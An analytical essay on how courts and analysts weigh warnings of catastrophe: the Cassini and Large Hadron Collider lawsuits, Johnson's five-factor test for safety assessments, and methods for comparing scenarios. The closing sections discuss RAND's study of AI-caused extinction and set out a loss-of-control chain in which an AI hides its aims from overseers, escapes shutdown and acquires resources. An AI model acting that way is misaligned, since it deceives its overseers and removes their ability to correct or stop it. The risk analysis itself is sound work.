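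To get an injunction, the plaintiffs also had to show that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in their favour. Ezra weighed the two small probabilities against the harms of delay, which would cost NASA about $1 million a day, lose some science, and leave a fuelled rocket standing dangerously on the pad. Although he had figures, he weighed the harms qualitatively and did not multiply the probabilities by any number of deaths. He also held it against the plaintiffs that they had sued only six days before the launch date, although NASA had finished its studies by August.

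After wind and a software problem delayed the launch, the plaintiffs asked for an injunction again, citing a grand jury's recent indictment of people at a company that had supplied substandard parts for the rocket and the probe. NASA showed that it had known about the problem for two years, had tested the parts and had replaced the bad ones. Ezra refused the injunction again, but said that this would have been "a different case" if NASA had been unable to show that the parts did not jeopardise safety. Evidence about this particular rocket might therefore have persuaded him, even though doubts about NASA's record had not.

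The Florida group had already failed to stop the launches of two other probes, Galileo in 1989 and Ulysses in 1990. Cassini also flew safely, but that is weak evidence that NASA's estimates were right. Even if the true risk on the launch pad had been a thousand times higher than NASA thought, there would have been a 99% chance that nobody was harmed.

### The collider in American courts

In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked the same court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland. They feared it would create a black hole that would consume the Earth, and wanted more safety reviews before anyone ran experiments. They sued CERN, the European organisation that operates the collider, and several American bodies that had helped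 pay for it.

According to Tan, an editor of a technology law journal, the American government gave three reasons to dismiss the case without discussing black holes. It argued that Sancho lacked standing, which requires an injury to the person suing, because he had not alleged a credible injury personal to him. The collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. The government also argued that CERN was responsible for the collider, and that the suit came too late because any American duty to review the project had arisen in 1997 or 1998.

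The argument about standing oddly implies that nobody in particular has the right to sue over a harm that would kill everyone. The legal blog Conflict of Laws remarked that one would expect any court to have jurisdiction (the power to hear a case) over the end of the world, since it would have serious consequences almost everywhere.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), ruling that her court had no jurisdiction over the collider. The environmental law that had applied to Cassini covers only a "major federal action". Gillmor found that the American contribution of $531 million did not qualify, because it was less than 10% of the construction cost, according to Computerworld's *Downed Hadron Collider faces 21m repairs*. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* noted that the collider was not running at the time.

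Wagner appealed and lost. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprinted the short ruling, in which three appeal judges held that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the American government did not control the collider. The first finding is the closest any American judge came to ruling on whether the collider was safe, but it meant only that Wagner had not shown enough to bring a case, and the judges did not discuss the physics. The second finding was the harder obstacle, since an order against American agencies would not have shut down a machine in Europe.

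### What a warning has to contain

German judges said more about warnings, because Germany's constitution protects life and physical integrity, which the Federal Constitutional Court interprets as requiring the state to protect people from danger. The court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, a type of nuclear reactor that produces new fuel as it runs. The law allowed officials to license a nuclear plant only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology.

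The judges upheld the law. They accepted that, with dangers as grave as those of nuclear power, even a slight probability of disaster triggers the state's duty. But they did not require lawmakers to exclude every danger with absolute certainty, because human knowledge has limits and such a demand would rule out almost any use of technology. They held that precaution has to go as far as "practical reason" requires, and that everyone in society has to bear the remaining uncertainty.

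Practical reason is a vague limit, and the same court had to make it more precise when a complaint about the collider reached it 32 years later. The complainant, a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. Because CERN is immune from lawsuits in its member states, she asked the court to make Germany, one of 20 members at the time, press for a limit on the collider's energy until someone had disproved the danger empirically.

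In *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010), the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint about a particle collider because it found her warning of catastrophe inadequate. The court could have avoided assessing the warning in at least two ways, but it used neither. It did not make her wait for a full trial in the lower courts, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before the trial ended, and if she was right, her loss of rights would be final. It also left open whether Germany has any duty to protect people from the acts of an international organisation, rather than rejecting her complaint on that ground.

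Some of the judges' reasoning favoured her. They held that the greater the possible harm to life and health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. A disaster of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded, judged by current science and technology. If there is an intelligible way for it to happen, and scientists are discussing it or experts cannot completely rule it out, the state must take precautions, or hold back if it is taking part in the activity itself.

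But the person giving the warning first has to make a coherent case that a danger exists, and the judges set minimum standards for that case. It must address counterexamples and attempted refutations at a technical level suited to the field, and its assumptions must not contradict established knowledge. A general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. The complainant had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

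A warning also may not depend on a chain of events that was made up for one particular experiment and that nobody can check independently. The judges thought that accepting such warnings would let people stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. For the same reason, the complainant could not fill the gaps in her case by demanding that the state prove her wrong. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, gave the court's reason in English: she had offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

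The judges also addressed the problem that Wright's formula had left open. They held that a warning must meet these standards however large the feared harm, even if it is the destruction of the Earth. A greater harm lowers the probability at which the state must act, but only if the warning meets the standards. This is a good answer to Pascal's mugger, whose claim would fail them because he never explains how he would pay.

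The judges deferred to the German government on the scientific dispute. The government had to consider every tenable scientific view, weigh those views, and analyze the risk properly. The courts could only check that it had done so. From the files, the judges concluded that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Most scientists who had studied the question rejected the premises of those models.

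These standards screen out groundless warnings, but they would also screen out some correct ones. Suppose an outsider had warned in 1954 that the designers of Castle Bravo must have left something out of their model, without being able to say that it was lithium-7. The outsider would have been right but would have failed the German test. People can seldom describe such an error before someone finds it. The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted that science is always open to correction, and counted what science has not yet discovered among the uncertainties that everyone has to live with.

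A European Union case raised the opposite question, of when regulators may act on a warning that a company disputes. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban. The EU's own scientific advisers had not found an immediate risk to public health.

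In 2002 the court now called the General Court upheld the ban. The judges held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. But they do not have to wait for conclusive proof if the data available at the time adequately support the risk. They may also depart from their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of at least equal scientific standing.

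### Which warnings succeeded

The warnings that led to action all concerned a kind of harm that doctors already knew. Asbestos had given workers cancer, lead had poisoned people at higher doses, and bacteria had become resistant to other antibiotics. The uncertainty was mostly about the dose or the route. The German judges made a similar distinction between the collider and their earlier nuclear cases. In the nuclear cases, nobody disputed that radioactivity can kill, only whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the German government denied that there was any danger at all. Cassini fits this pattern less well, because plutonium was a known hazard and the dispute was about how likely an accident was to release it.

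Which side the government took explains the results even better, because its side won all seven of the main cases. Judges let governments restrict asbestos, lead and antibiotics, but also let them launch plutonium, license a reactor and support a collider. Seven well-known cases are not a random sample, and the lead case was decided by a single vote. Still, the results are as consistent with judges trusting the government's experts as with judges recognising a good scenario. Separating these explanations would require cases in which a court overruled a government that had backed a poor warning or ignored a good one. The panel that first struck down the lead limits did overrule the government, but its decision did not stand.

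Courts have avoided claims of exotic catastrophe, in which nobody has ever observed the feared mechanism, more often than they have judged them. American judges resolved the collider litigation by asking who had paid for the collider, who controlled it and who was entitled to sue. The German judges did examine the warning, and they explained more fully than any other court in these cases what such a warning must contain, but they too left the assessment of the physics to the government. None of these courts ordered anyone to stop an activity because of the risk of an exotic catastrophe, and none found for itself that the catastrophe could not happen.

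## How does the proposed qualitative test for courts work?

Johnson designed his test for a judge who has to decide whether to stop an experiment but cannot tell whether the scientists' safety assessment is right. The judge looks at how the assessors worked, what they assumed and what they stood to gain, and decides how far to trust their conclusion. Johnson calls this qualitative meta-analysis, but it does not pool the statistics of many studies as meta-analysis in medicine does. *The Black Hole Case* proposed the test in 2009 with four factors, and Johnson added a fifth in 2021. None of the courts that dealt with the collider used it.

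Johnson intends the test to fit into existing American law. Some federal courts will grant a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the trial, if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. When the feared harm is the end of the world, the balance always tips that way, so the case depends on whether the questions are serious. Johnson wants judges to use his factors to decide that.

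### Why not leave it to the experts?

Courts normally hear experts on difficult science, but Johnson doubts that anyone could find a disinterested expert on the collider. About half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, and many of the others know them or would like to. When CERN set up a safety group in 2007, all five members were physicists from its own theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, co-wrote the paper that the group's 2008 report mainly relied on. The other author, Steven Giddings, did not work for CERN at the time but expected to take up a visiting position there. Johnson acknowledges that a physics journal had the paper reviewed and that anyone could read and criticise it. But he gives little weight to the fact that physicists didn't object, because all of them had some stake in the answer.

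Experts may also need knowledge that only the experiment can provide. One argument for the collider's safety relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make tiny black holes evaporate. Nobody had observed it, and the collider was one of the few places where anyone might. How fast a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on whether space has hidden extra dimensions, which physicists also hoped to learn from the collider. Giddings and Mangano calculated that such a black hole would take many billions of years to become a threat if there are eight or more dimensions, counting time as one, but perhaps only 300,000 years if there are five.

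A very low probability would not settle the matter either, because of assessment error. Mangano once mentioned a probability below one in 10⁴⁰. Johnson would ignore a risk that small if he could be sure of the reasoning behind it.

A court could dismiss such claims as trivial. Johnson accepts this if the worst possible outcome is a single death, since the risk may be small enough to ignore even after allowing for mistakes, but he rejects it if millions could die. This distinction is expected-value reasoning without the numbers. It has the weakness that Pascal's mugger exploited, which is that a very unlikely claim can still prevail if the stakes it describes are large enough.

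A court could also refuse to decide. Johnson thinks this would be arbitrary, because judges and juries decide every day, without any figures, whether a driver or a shopkeeper took reasonable care. When American federal courts abstain, it is usually because a state court can hear the case or because the question belongs to elected politicians. If every court abstained from a case like the collider's, nobody would hear it, and Johnson thinks voters and politicians give too little attention to remote dangers. He also points out that physicists themselves rely on qualitative judgement. For example, they must judge whether cosmic rays, the particles that strike the Earth from space, are similar enough to the particles in a collider to show that the collider is safe.

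### How the collider's safety argument changed

Johnson's main evidence is the history of the safety argument. In 1999 an older collider was about to start up at Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island, and the press asked whether it could create a black hole. A panel of physicists answered that no collider would be powerful enough for the foreseeable future. But in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the collider CERN was already building might produce black holes if space has extra dimensions.

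A study commissioned by CERN concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would be harmless because Hawking radiation would make them evaporate almost at once. In 2004 William Unruh, one of the pioneers of that theory, questioned it. CERN then commissioned more work, and in 2008 Giddings and Mangano published an argument that would hold even if black holes do not evaporate. They found that in some scenarios a black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. For the rest they relied on white dwarfs, very dense stars that cosmic rays have long been striking. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, these would have consumed the white dwarfs, but astronomers can still see the stars. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied that this did not rule out the danger, and Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points.

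According to Johnson, physicists repeatedly announced a confident conclusion, met a surprise, and then announced another confident conclusion on different grounds. He suspects that they were working towards a result they had already chosen. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion".

But the history can be read more favourably. Ellis was explaining that every new worry has the same answer, because cosmic rays already produce such collisions in nature. Johnson also says that CERN abandoned the argument from Hawking radiation. Arvidsson's doctoral thesis, *Safeguarding the Far Future* (2023), which examines Johnson's proposal at length, cites Larsen's claim in the book *Particle Panic!* that the 2008 report still gave Hawking radiation as one of its reasons. If Larsen is right, CERN kept its old argument and added an independent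 one, which would make the safety case stronger. The physicists of 1999 were still confidently wrong, but about whether a collider could make black holes, not about whether those black holes would be dangerous.

### What a judge would ask

Johnson's five factors amount to five questions about a safety assessment:

1. Defective theory: is the theory behind it new, or still changing quickly?
2. Faulty scientific work: how much does it depend on untested assumptions, complicated calculations and other people's data?
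3. Credulity and neglect: would the assessors' psychology or organisation make them likely to overlook a danger?
4. Lack of independence: do the assessors have ties to the project, or gain if it goes ahead?
5. Fraud: might someone have lied or invented results?

The question about theory could be used to object to any experiment, because any scientific theory might turn out to be wrong. People once believed that the stars were points of light on an enormous sphere, but that is no reason to stop an experiment today. Johnson therefore wants judges to consider how old the particular theory is and whether specialists are still publishing papers for and against it, rather than the general fact that science changes. CERN's scientific policy committee said that the safety case rested on "firmly established theory", but Ellis called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject".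 A judge could reasonably trust such a theory less than one that engineers have used for a century.

Castle Bravo is Johnson's best example of faulty work. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up 60% of the bomb's untried lithium fuel, would not react, and they left it out of their model. Johnson gives their prediction as about five megatons, a third of the actual yield. Another bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, also about three times the prediction, and Johnson blames the same assumption. Nobody could have calculated in advance how likely the model was to be wrong, but an outsider could have noticed that the fuel was new and that the prediction depended on more than half of it not reacting. That would have been a good reason to keep ships further away, though it would not have shown whether the bomb would be stronger or weaker than predicted.

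The collider's safety case has its own assumptions. Giddings and Mangano's model of slow growth assumes that a black hole would absorb protons and neutrons but not electrons. Johnson says that the paper contains many such assumptions and that some may be wrong, though he does not say that this one is. The argument from white dwarfs relied on eight stars, and the data for five came from a single paper. The astronomers who observed them probably did not know that anyone would use their results to decide whether an experiment could destroy the Earth.

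Earlier work on collider safety contained mistakes. Three CERN physicists had concluded that Brookhaven's collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that their calculation showed only that the collider was unlikely to destroy the Earth very early in such a run, which left open a high probability of destruction later. Arvidsson adds that the Brookhaven machine had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found and repaired another gap in its safety argument, which had relied partly on the Earth's own survival. At CERN's own collider, a magnet blew up during a test in 2007 because its designers had got a basic balance of forces wrong, and nobody caught the mistake in four engineering reviews.

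None of these errors put anyone in danger from a black hole, but they are better evidence for Johnson's test than error rates from medical journals, because they come from the same field and expert reviewers missed several of them.

Credulity and neglect are harder to prove. People tend to underrate dangers they find hard to imagine, and to assume that somebody will solve a problem later. Johnson argues that experts share these tendencies and that an organisation can make the tendencies worse. In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Investigators found that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", since managers had ignored engineers' concerns and several near misses. A judge could look for similar signs at a laboratory, for example by asking whether staff can raise doubts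 without harming their careers. The judge would also consider how simple the safety argument is, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for wishful thinking than a short one. The collider's safety argument is long and involves many judgement calls.

Independence is probably the easiest factor for a court to assess. Lawyers routinely ask witnesses who pays them and what they stand to gain, and a judge doesn't need to understand black holes to see that CERN's own theorists assessed its collider.

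Fraud matters least in the collider case. Johnson cites a book by the journalist Gary Taubes, who reported that a CERN physicist presented invented data in the 1960s after an experiment failed. But he stresses that nothing suggests dishonesty in the collider's safety work. Without evidence against the people involved, one past case of cheating in their field should count for very little.

In 2009 Johnson thought the collider case looked "unpromising for CERN" but left the decision to a judge who could question witnesses and demand documents. In 2021 he thought a court might find the safety assessment unpersuasive.

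### Two further checks

Johnson also wants judges to remember that scientists and the public have different stakes in an experiment. Many physicists had spent their careers waiting for the collider, while most people get very little from it, so physicists can be expected to accept a larger risk. This matters because experts often give opinions on both how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable, but their training gives them authority only on its size.

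He illustrates the difference with physicists' standards. Physicists announce a new particle only if random noise would produce such strong evidence less than about once in 3.5 million tries, but the Brookhaven panel was comfortable with a ceiling of one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth. This comparison is only suggestive because the two figures measure different things.

The other check is to compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about risks elsewhere. Lisa Randall, a well-known particle physicist, called the risk of dangerous black holes from the collider "essentially nonexistent". In the same book, she discussed the financial crisis and complained that financial experts had ignored unlikely events, hidden their prejudices in their assumptions and had conflicts of interest. Johnson thinks all these criticisms apply equally well to colliders. Randall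 noticed the tension herself and admitted she did not quite know how to resolve it.

This would be a good line of questioning in court, but it cannot show which of the two opinions is wrong. Randall may be right to trust physicists more than economists, since physicists have tested most of their theories far more severely. The comparison is most useful when an expert relies on untested physics, such as Hawking radiation.

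### Could a defendant ever win?

Johnson sensibly requires that each side be able to win sometimes under his test. Plaintiffs clearly could. It is less clear how anyone running an ambitious experiment could, because such experiments usually involve recent theory and complicated models, and the people who understand them best tend to work on them. Johnson gives the factors no weights and sets no threshold, and in 2009 he wrote that a judge could grant an injunction based on any one of them. The only project he works through in detail does badly on four of the five factors.

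Johnson's articles don't specify how much weight each factor should get, and the Cassini launch shows how much that matters. By 1997 engineers had decades of experience with rockets, and doctors knew that plutonium was dangerous, so the underlying theory was fairly secure. But NASA had written the environmental studies itself, and its culture had contributed to the loss of *Challenger* 11 years earlier. A judge could have stopped the launch if one bad factor was enough, but it might well have gone ahead if the judge had to weigh all the factors together.

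Operators can improve some of the factors by hiring outside assessors, publishing their safety case years in advance and protecting staff who raise doubts. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested having one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. But operators cannot change how new a theory is, and they can seldom make a complicated argument simple. Careful operators could therefore win if judges gave the most weight to independence and openness, but hardly any frontier experiment would pass if judges gave the most weight to the newness of the theory. Johnson's condition is met only if judges weight the factors correctly, and he does not tell them how to do so.

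Arvidsson raises a related worry about circularity. A reviewer who distrusts an assessment because it may contain hidden mistakes can distrust the corrected version for the same reason, so no assessment will ever be good enough. He proposes delaying experiments instead of banning them. During the delay, critics can search for errors, and a disputed theory will either fail or become established, so the reasons for waiting should gradually disappear. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that CERN should take "a decade or five" to think before running the collider. Arvidsson is willing to consider a century, which he thinks is short compared with the future that humanity could lose.

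A delay could still let operators win eventually. But to a physicist, a 50-year delay would be little different from a ban, and some knowledge can come only from running the experiment. Nobody delayed the collider for safety reviews, and by 2012 physicists had used it to find the Higgs boson, which they had sought for decades. A judge who applied Johnson's factors strictly in 2008 might have postponed that discovery by a generation. The Earth's survival so far is only weak evidence that the safety assessment was sound, because a slowly growing black hole would not have destroyed the planet yet.

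### Judging people instead of arguments

Evidence of bias can never refute a safety argument, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. When Johnson first proposed his idea on a blog in 2008, one commenter objected that a ruling would be "profoundly unpersuasive" if the judge had given up on the science. Ellis later made a similar complaint, that a court's job is to find the truth. Arvidsson replies that the judge would still be looking for the truth, but by a different method.

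Arvidsson's reply is reasonable but incomplete. People who cannot check a proof have good reason to care whether its author is careful and honest, and two of Johnson's factors concern the scientific work. But evidence about the author is a substitute for checking the proof, so it should count for less once someone competent and independent has checked it.

A more serious problem is that a judge would apply the factors only to the people who say an experiment is safe. The people who say it is dangerous may also be careless, biased or eager for attention. The factors also include no standard for the warning itself. Johnson does expect a warning to have some scientific support. When a physicist joked that the collider might also produce dragons, because quantum mechanics gives almost anything a tiny probability, Johnson replied that the critics were relying on published theory about black holes.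 But he did not make this requirement part of the test, so a judge would have to take it from somewhere else, perhaps from the German court that demanded a coherent account of how the disaster would happen.

### Courts, regulators and cost-benefit analysis

Arvidsson adopts Johnson's original four factors for judging whether an assessment is reliable, but doubts that courts are the best place to apply them. A regulator can employ specialists, carry out its own investigations and act before anyone sues. A court is slow and mostly depends on the evidence the two sides choose to present. When opponents of the collider went to the European Court of Human Rights, a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years. Judges also have to consider their careers, and one who stopped a multi-billion-dollar project because of an outsider's theory could expect a lot of criticism.

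Johnson prefers courts because judges have no stake in the experiment and anyone affected can bring a complaint. He also thinks the US Congress is unlikely to act until a large enough disaster forces it to. Arvidsson objects that Johnson never properly compares courts with regulators, and that the lawsuits in his own examples failed. This is a fair criticism of Johnson's choice of institution, but it doesn't weaken the factors, since a regulator could ask the same five questions.

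The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner proposed such a regulator in *Catastrophe* (2004). A federal board would review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Posner also applied cost-benefit analysis to colliders, putting a price on the lives at stake and multiplying it by the probability of losing them. He used a lower price per life when the probability of death was very small, because people demand disproportionately little money to accept tiny risks. Johnson objects that the loss of a life is just as great when the risk was one in a billion.

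He redoes the calculation with a standard value of $5 million per life, which puts the loss of six billion people at $30 quadrillion. He then includes future lives, valuing each year of life at $129,000 and assuming a constant population for the five billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth. This raises the loss to about $3.9 septillion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected cost of $3.9 quadrillion. Finally, he points out that American law generally awards no damages for death itself, only for the victim's suffering beforehand and the family's loss. On that basis, the damages for an instant end of the world might be zero.

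The benefits are just as hard to value in money. Physicists readily admit that colliders earn no financial return, and Posner noted that this "stumps people who want to argue that the costs exceed the benefits".

Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little help. His figure of zero is only a debating point, since nobody designed the rules on compensation to measure what humanity is worth. But the larger of his other two totals is more than 100 million times the smaller. The difference comes mostly from whether future generations are counted, and no economist can settle by measurement whether they should be. Posner's method still has the advantage that two judges who disagree about the result can compare their inputs and find exactly where they differ. Judges who disagree about Johnson's factors may accept all the same facts, and his articles don't explain how to tell which of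 them weighed those facts correctly.

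## Which catastrophe scenarios deserve to be taken seriously?

Johnson's five questions are about the people who call a project safe, so they don't help anyone compare the dangers. AI researchers have described many dangers. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and the conversion of the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Deciding which of these to worry about means comparing stories about events, and the people who decide facts in court have the most practice at this.

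### How courts compare accounts of the past

According to the relative plausibility theory of the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, judges and juries ask which account best explains the evidence, rather than working out how probable each claim is. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution wins only if there is a plausible account in which the defendant is guilty and no plausible account in which the defendant is innocent.

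Probabilities cause trouble when a claim has several parts. If a plaintiff must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury, and the evidence makes each part 60% probable, independently of the other, then each is more likely true than not, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. It is unclear whether the plaintiff should win. In *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, Pardo and Allen (2018) defend their theory, relative plausibility, against critics who want to solve this "conjunction problem" with a better theory of probability. Wittlin replies in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* that relative plausibility has the same problem and also lacks an objective way to measure the strength of evidence, though neither fault seriously threatens the accuracy of verdicts. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because they usually need more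 steps than a lawsuit has parts. A story made of six fairly believable steps can still sound fairly believable, even though Carlsmith's six steps came to only about 5% when multiplied.

Dutch researchers have developed a more detailed method for criminal cases. *The scenario theory about evidence in criminal law* (Mackor and van Koppen, 2021) treats a scenario as a set of hypotheses in chronological order, at least some of them causally linked. The court asks whether the scenario is complete and how much of the evidence it explains. The court should also try to disprove the scenario, because people naturally look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

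The most useful evidence is what Mackor and van Koppen call a discriminating fact, which one scenario explains better than its rivals. If a defendant claims he was at home, a witness who saw him near the crime helps the prosecution. The same witness helps much less if the defendant claims he was visiting a friend who lives nearby. They also think it matters when someone came up with the scenario. A suspect who gives a detailed account before knowing what the police have found takes a risk that a suspect who waits to see the evidence avoids.

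The scenario approach is weakest in its account of plausibility. Mackor and van Koppen concede that it is unclear how a scenario's fit with background knowledge differs from its probability before anyone looks at the evidence. In *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, Di Bello (2019) argues that without a clear account of plausibility, their approach also lacks a clear account of proof beyond reasonable doubt. This objection is fair, and it also applies to scenarios about the future. But people who cannot agree on a definition of plausibility can often still agree on which step of a scenario lacks support.

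### When nothing has happened yet

Investigators can ask which account of a burglary best explains the traces it left, such as a broken window. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has left no traces, so people comparing scenarios can only look for evidence about conditions that already exist and steps that may have begun.

A court also has to settle on one account of what happened, whereas someone preparing for the future can take several seriously at once. People wear seat belts even though the most plausible account of a car journey is that everyone arrives safely. Similarly, a catastrophe scenario only has to be a good enough account of the next 20 years to deserve attention, not the best one, although "good enough" is harder to define than "best".

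Another danger is choosing from a list of scenarios that doesn't include the true one, which philosophers call a bad lot. In a trial, the prosecution and the defence have strong reasons to propose alternatives, but nobody has that job when the scenarios are about the future. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, counts neglecting relevant possibilities among the characteristic mistakes in reasoning with scenarios.

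Warnings about the future are easier to judge in one respect, because people have to make them before the evidence arrives. This only helps if they write the warning down in enough detail that later events could contradict it, and don't quietly revise it if events do contradict it.

The philosopher Gregor Betz developed his approach mainly for climate science, where researchers often cannot produce reliable probabilities. He calls a statement seriously possible if it is consistent with everything people know at the time. This gives three groups of scenarios: those that scientists have shown to be possible in this sense, those they have ruled out because they contradict something known, and those that somebody has described but nobody has either shown to be possible or ruled out.

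*What's the worst case?* (2010) argues that the traditional vocabulary leads to a dilemma because it doesn't separate types of possibility. If scientists report only the dangers they have shown to be possible, they will leave out some real ones, but if they report every danger they can't rule out, they will include almost anything. Betz now thinks scientists don't have to choose, because all three types of possibility are relevant to policy as long as scientists say which type each danger belongs to.

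This helps, but it leaves an enormous number of scenarios that nobody has ruled out. One is an alien invasion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments don't worry much about that. To set priorities, governments need some way to rank these scenarios.

In the storyline approach, which the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues set out in 2018, analysts assume that a scenario's conditions hold instead of estimating how likely they are. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how events could unfold. For example, how dry Mediterranean winters become depends partly on how much the upper atmosphere warms in the tropics and on whether the winds high above the Arctic strengthen. A water company can assume both changes are large and check whether its reservoirs would still fill. The company doesn't need to know the probability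 of that combination, but it does need good reason to think it could occur.

An AI company could do the same by supposing that a system had copied itself to computers outside the company, and asking who would notice and what they could do. This might well expose a gap in its defences. But an AI storyline has to rely much more on guesses than a climate storyline does, because climate scientists can use physics to work out much of what follows from a given pattern of winds, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what an escaped AI system would do next.

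### Trying to show that AI could not kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could exterminate humanity. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A disaster that left survivors able to rebuild did not count as extinction.

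The researchers examined three ways AI might cause human extinction, including nuclear war and a pandemic. Nuclear war seemed insufficient, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A pandemic was harder to dismiss, because they thought nearly complete lethality was probably achievable. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They also expected some communities to isolate themselves, so AI would have to find another way to reach them.

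Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic produced every year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas people could escape the warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles.

The study's verdicts, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), fit Betz's three groups fairly well. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It could not tell whether the pandemic scenario was likely, but could not rule it out. It called the gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unsure how AI would be instrumental in releasing them. So extinction from the gases is possible, but people have only described AI's part in it.

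In all three cases, an AI would need to have human extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but that somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

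The team gave no probability. Vermeer mentions forecasts of 0 to 10% for extinction by 2100 and says the team doubted they were useful for making policy or reducing risk. Working through the physical obstacles led to more specific advice, which was to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the potent gases and watch more closely for pandemics. A government that had only a 5% estimate would not know which of these to do.

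The finding about nuclear war is the easiest to read too much into, because it applies only to nuclear weapons used alone. The team noted that a disease would not need to kill over 99% of people if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

A more basic objection is that many of the obstacles RAND found may be obstacles to taking over. In the comments on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post answering the study, one contributor argues that an AI that had already taken control of humanity could do as it liked and would have billions of years to do it. Such an AI would already have the physical control that RAND lists as a requirement, and would not need to hide. If this is right, the study provides much less reassurance about what would happen after a takeover.

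### Four questions about a scenario

Engineers who study the safety of nuclear plants and aircraft lay out the causal steps from a source of danger to the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published AI scenarios usually leave out some of these steps. Many risk estimates measure only what a model can do, but a capability harms nobody until someone or something uses it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, with few systematic ways to compare scenarios.

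No accepted test exists, then, but the methods used in courts, climate science and the RAND study suggest four questions:

1. Does the scenario give a cause for every step from present conditions to the stated harm?
2. What evidence supports each step, apart from the story itself?
3. How many steps have no such evidence?
4. What would people see early on if the scenario were under way that they would not see otherwise?

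A gap in the chain means that nobody has yet given the coherent account that the German court demanded of the collider's critic, though the scenario may still be possible. Evidence for a step is best when it comes from several independent sources, such as a historical case and an experiment. Mackor and van Koppen call this robustness, and they also use the word for how hard people have searched for counterevidence and rival accounts. In that second sense, an unsupported step that critics have attacked for ten years is more robust than one that nobody has examined.

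Counting unsupported steps is crude, because anyone can make a scenario look weaker by splitting one step into three. The scenarios in a comparison should therefore have about the same level of detail. A comparison should also consider whether a step can happen in more than one way. If an AI system could get money by theft, fraud or honest work, the scenario does not depend on any one of them. Choosing one and describing it vividly may make the scenario more convincing but less likely.

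### Loss of control

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summarises the fear of losing control as an autonomous system that deceives its overseers, copies itself, evades safeguards and resists being shut down. As a causal chain it might go like this:

1. Companies build AI systems that can carry out long plans with little supervision.
2. One of these systems pursues an aim that its developers did not intend, and hides this from them.
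3. It gets beyond the reach of the people who could switch it off.
4. It acquires enough money, equipment or human help to defeat attempts to stop it.
5. People never regain control.

The chain is complete and contradicts nothing scientists know. The evidence for the opening step is strong, since developers are openly trying to build such systems and AI can already do software tasks that take an expert hours. There is some evidence for hidden aims. Vermeer notes that developers have observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception, but this does not show that a system would keep to an aim of its own for months.

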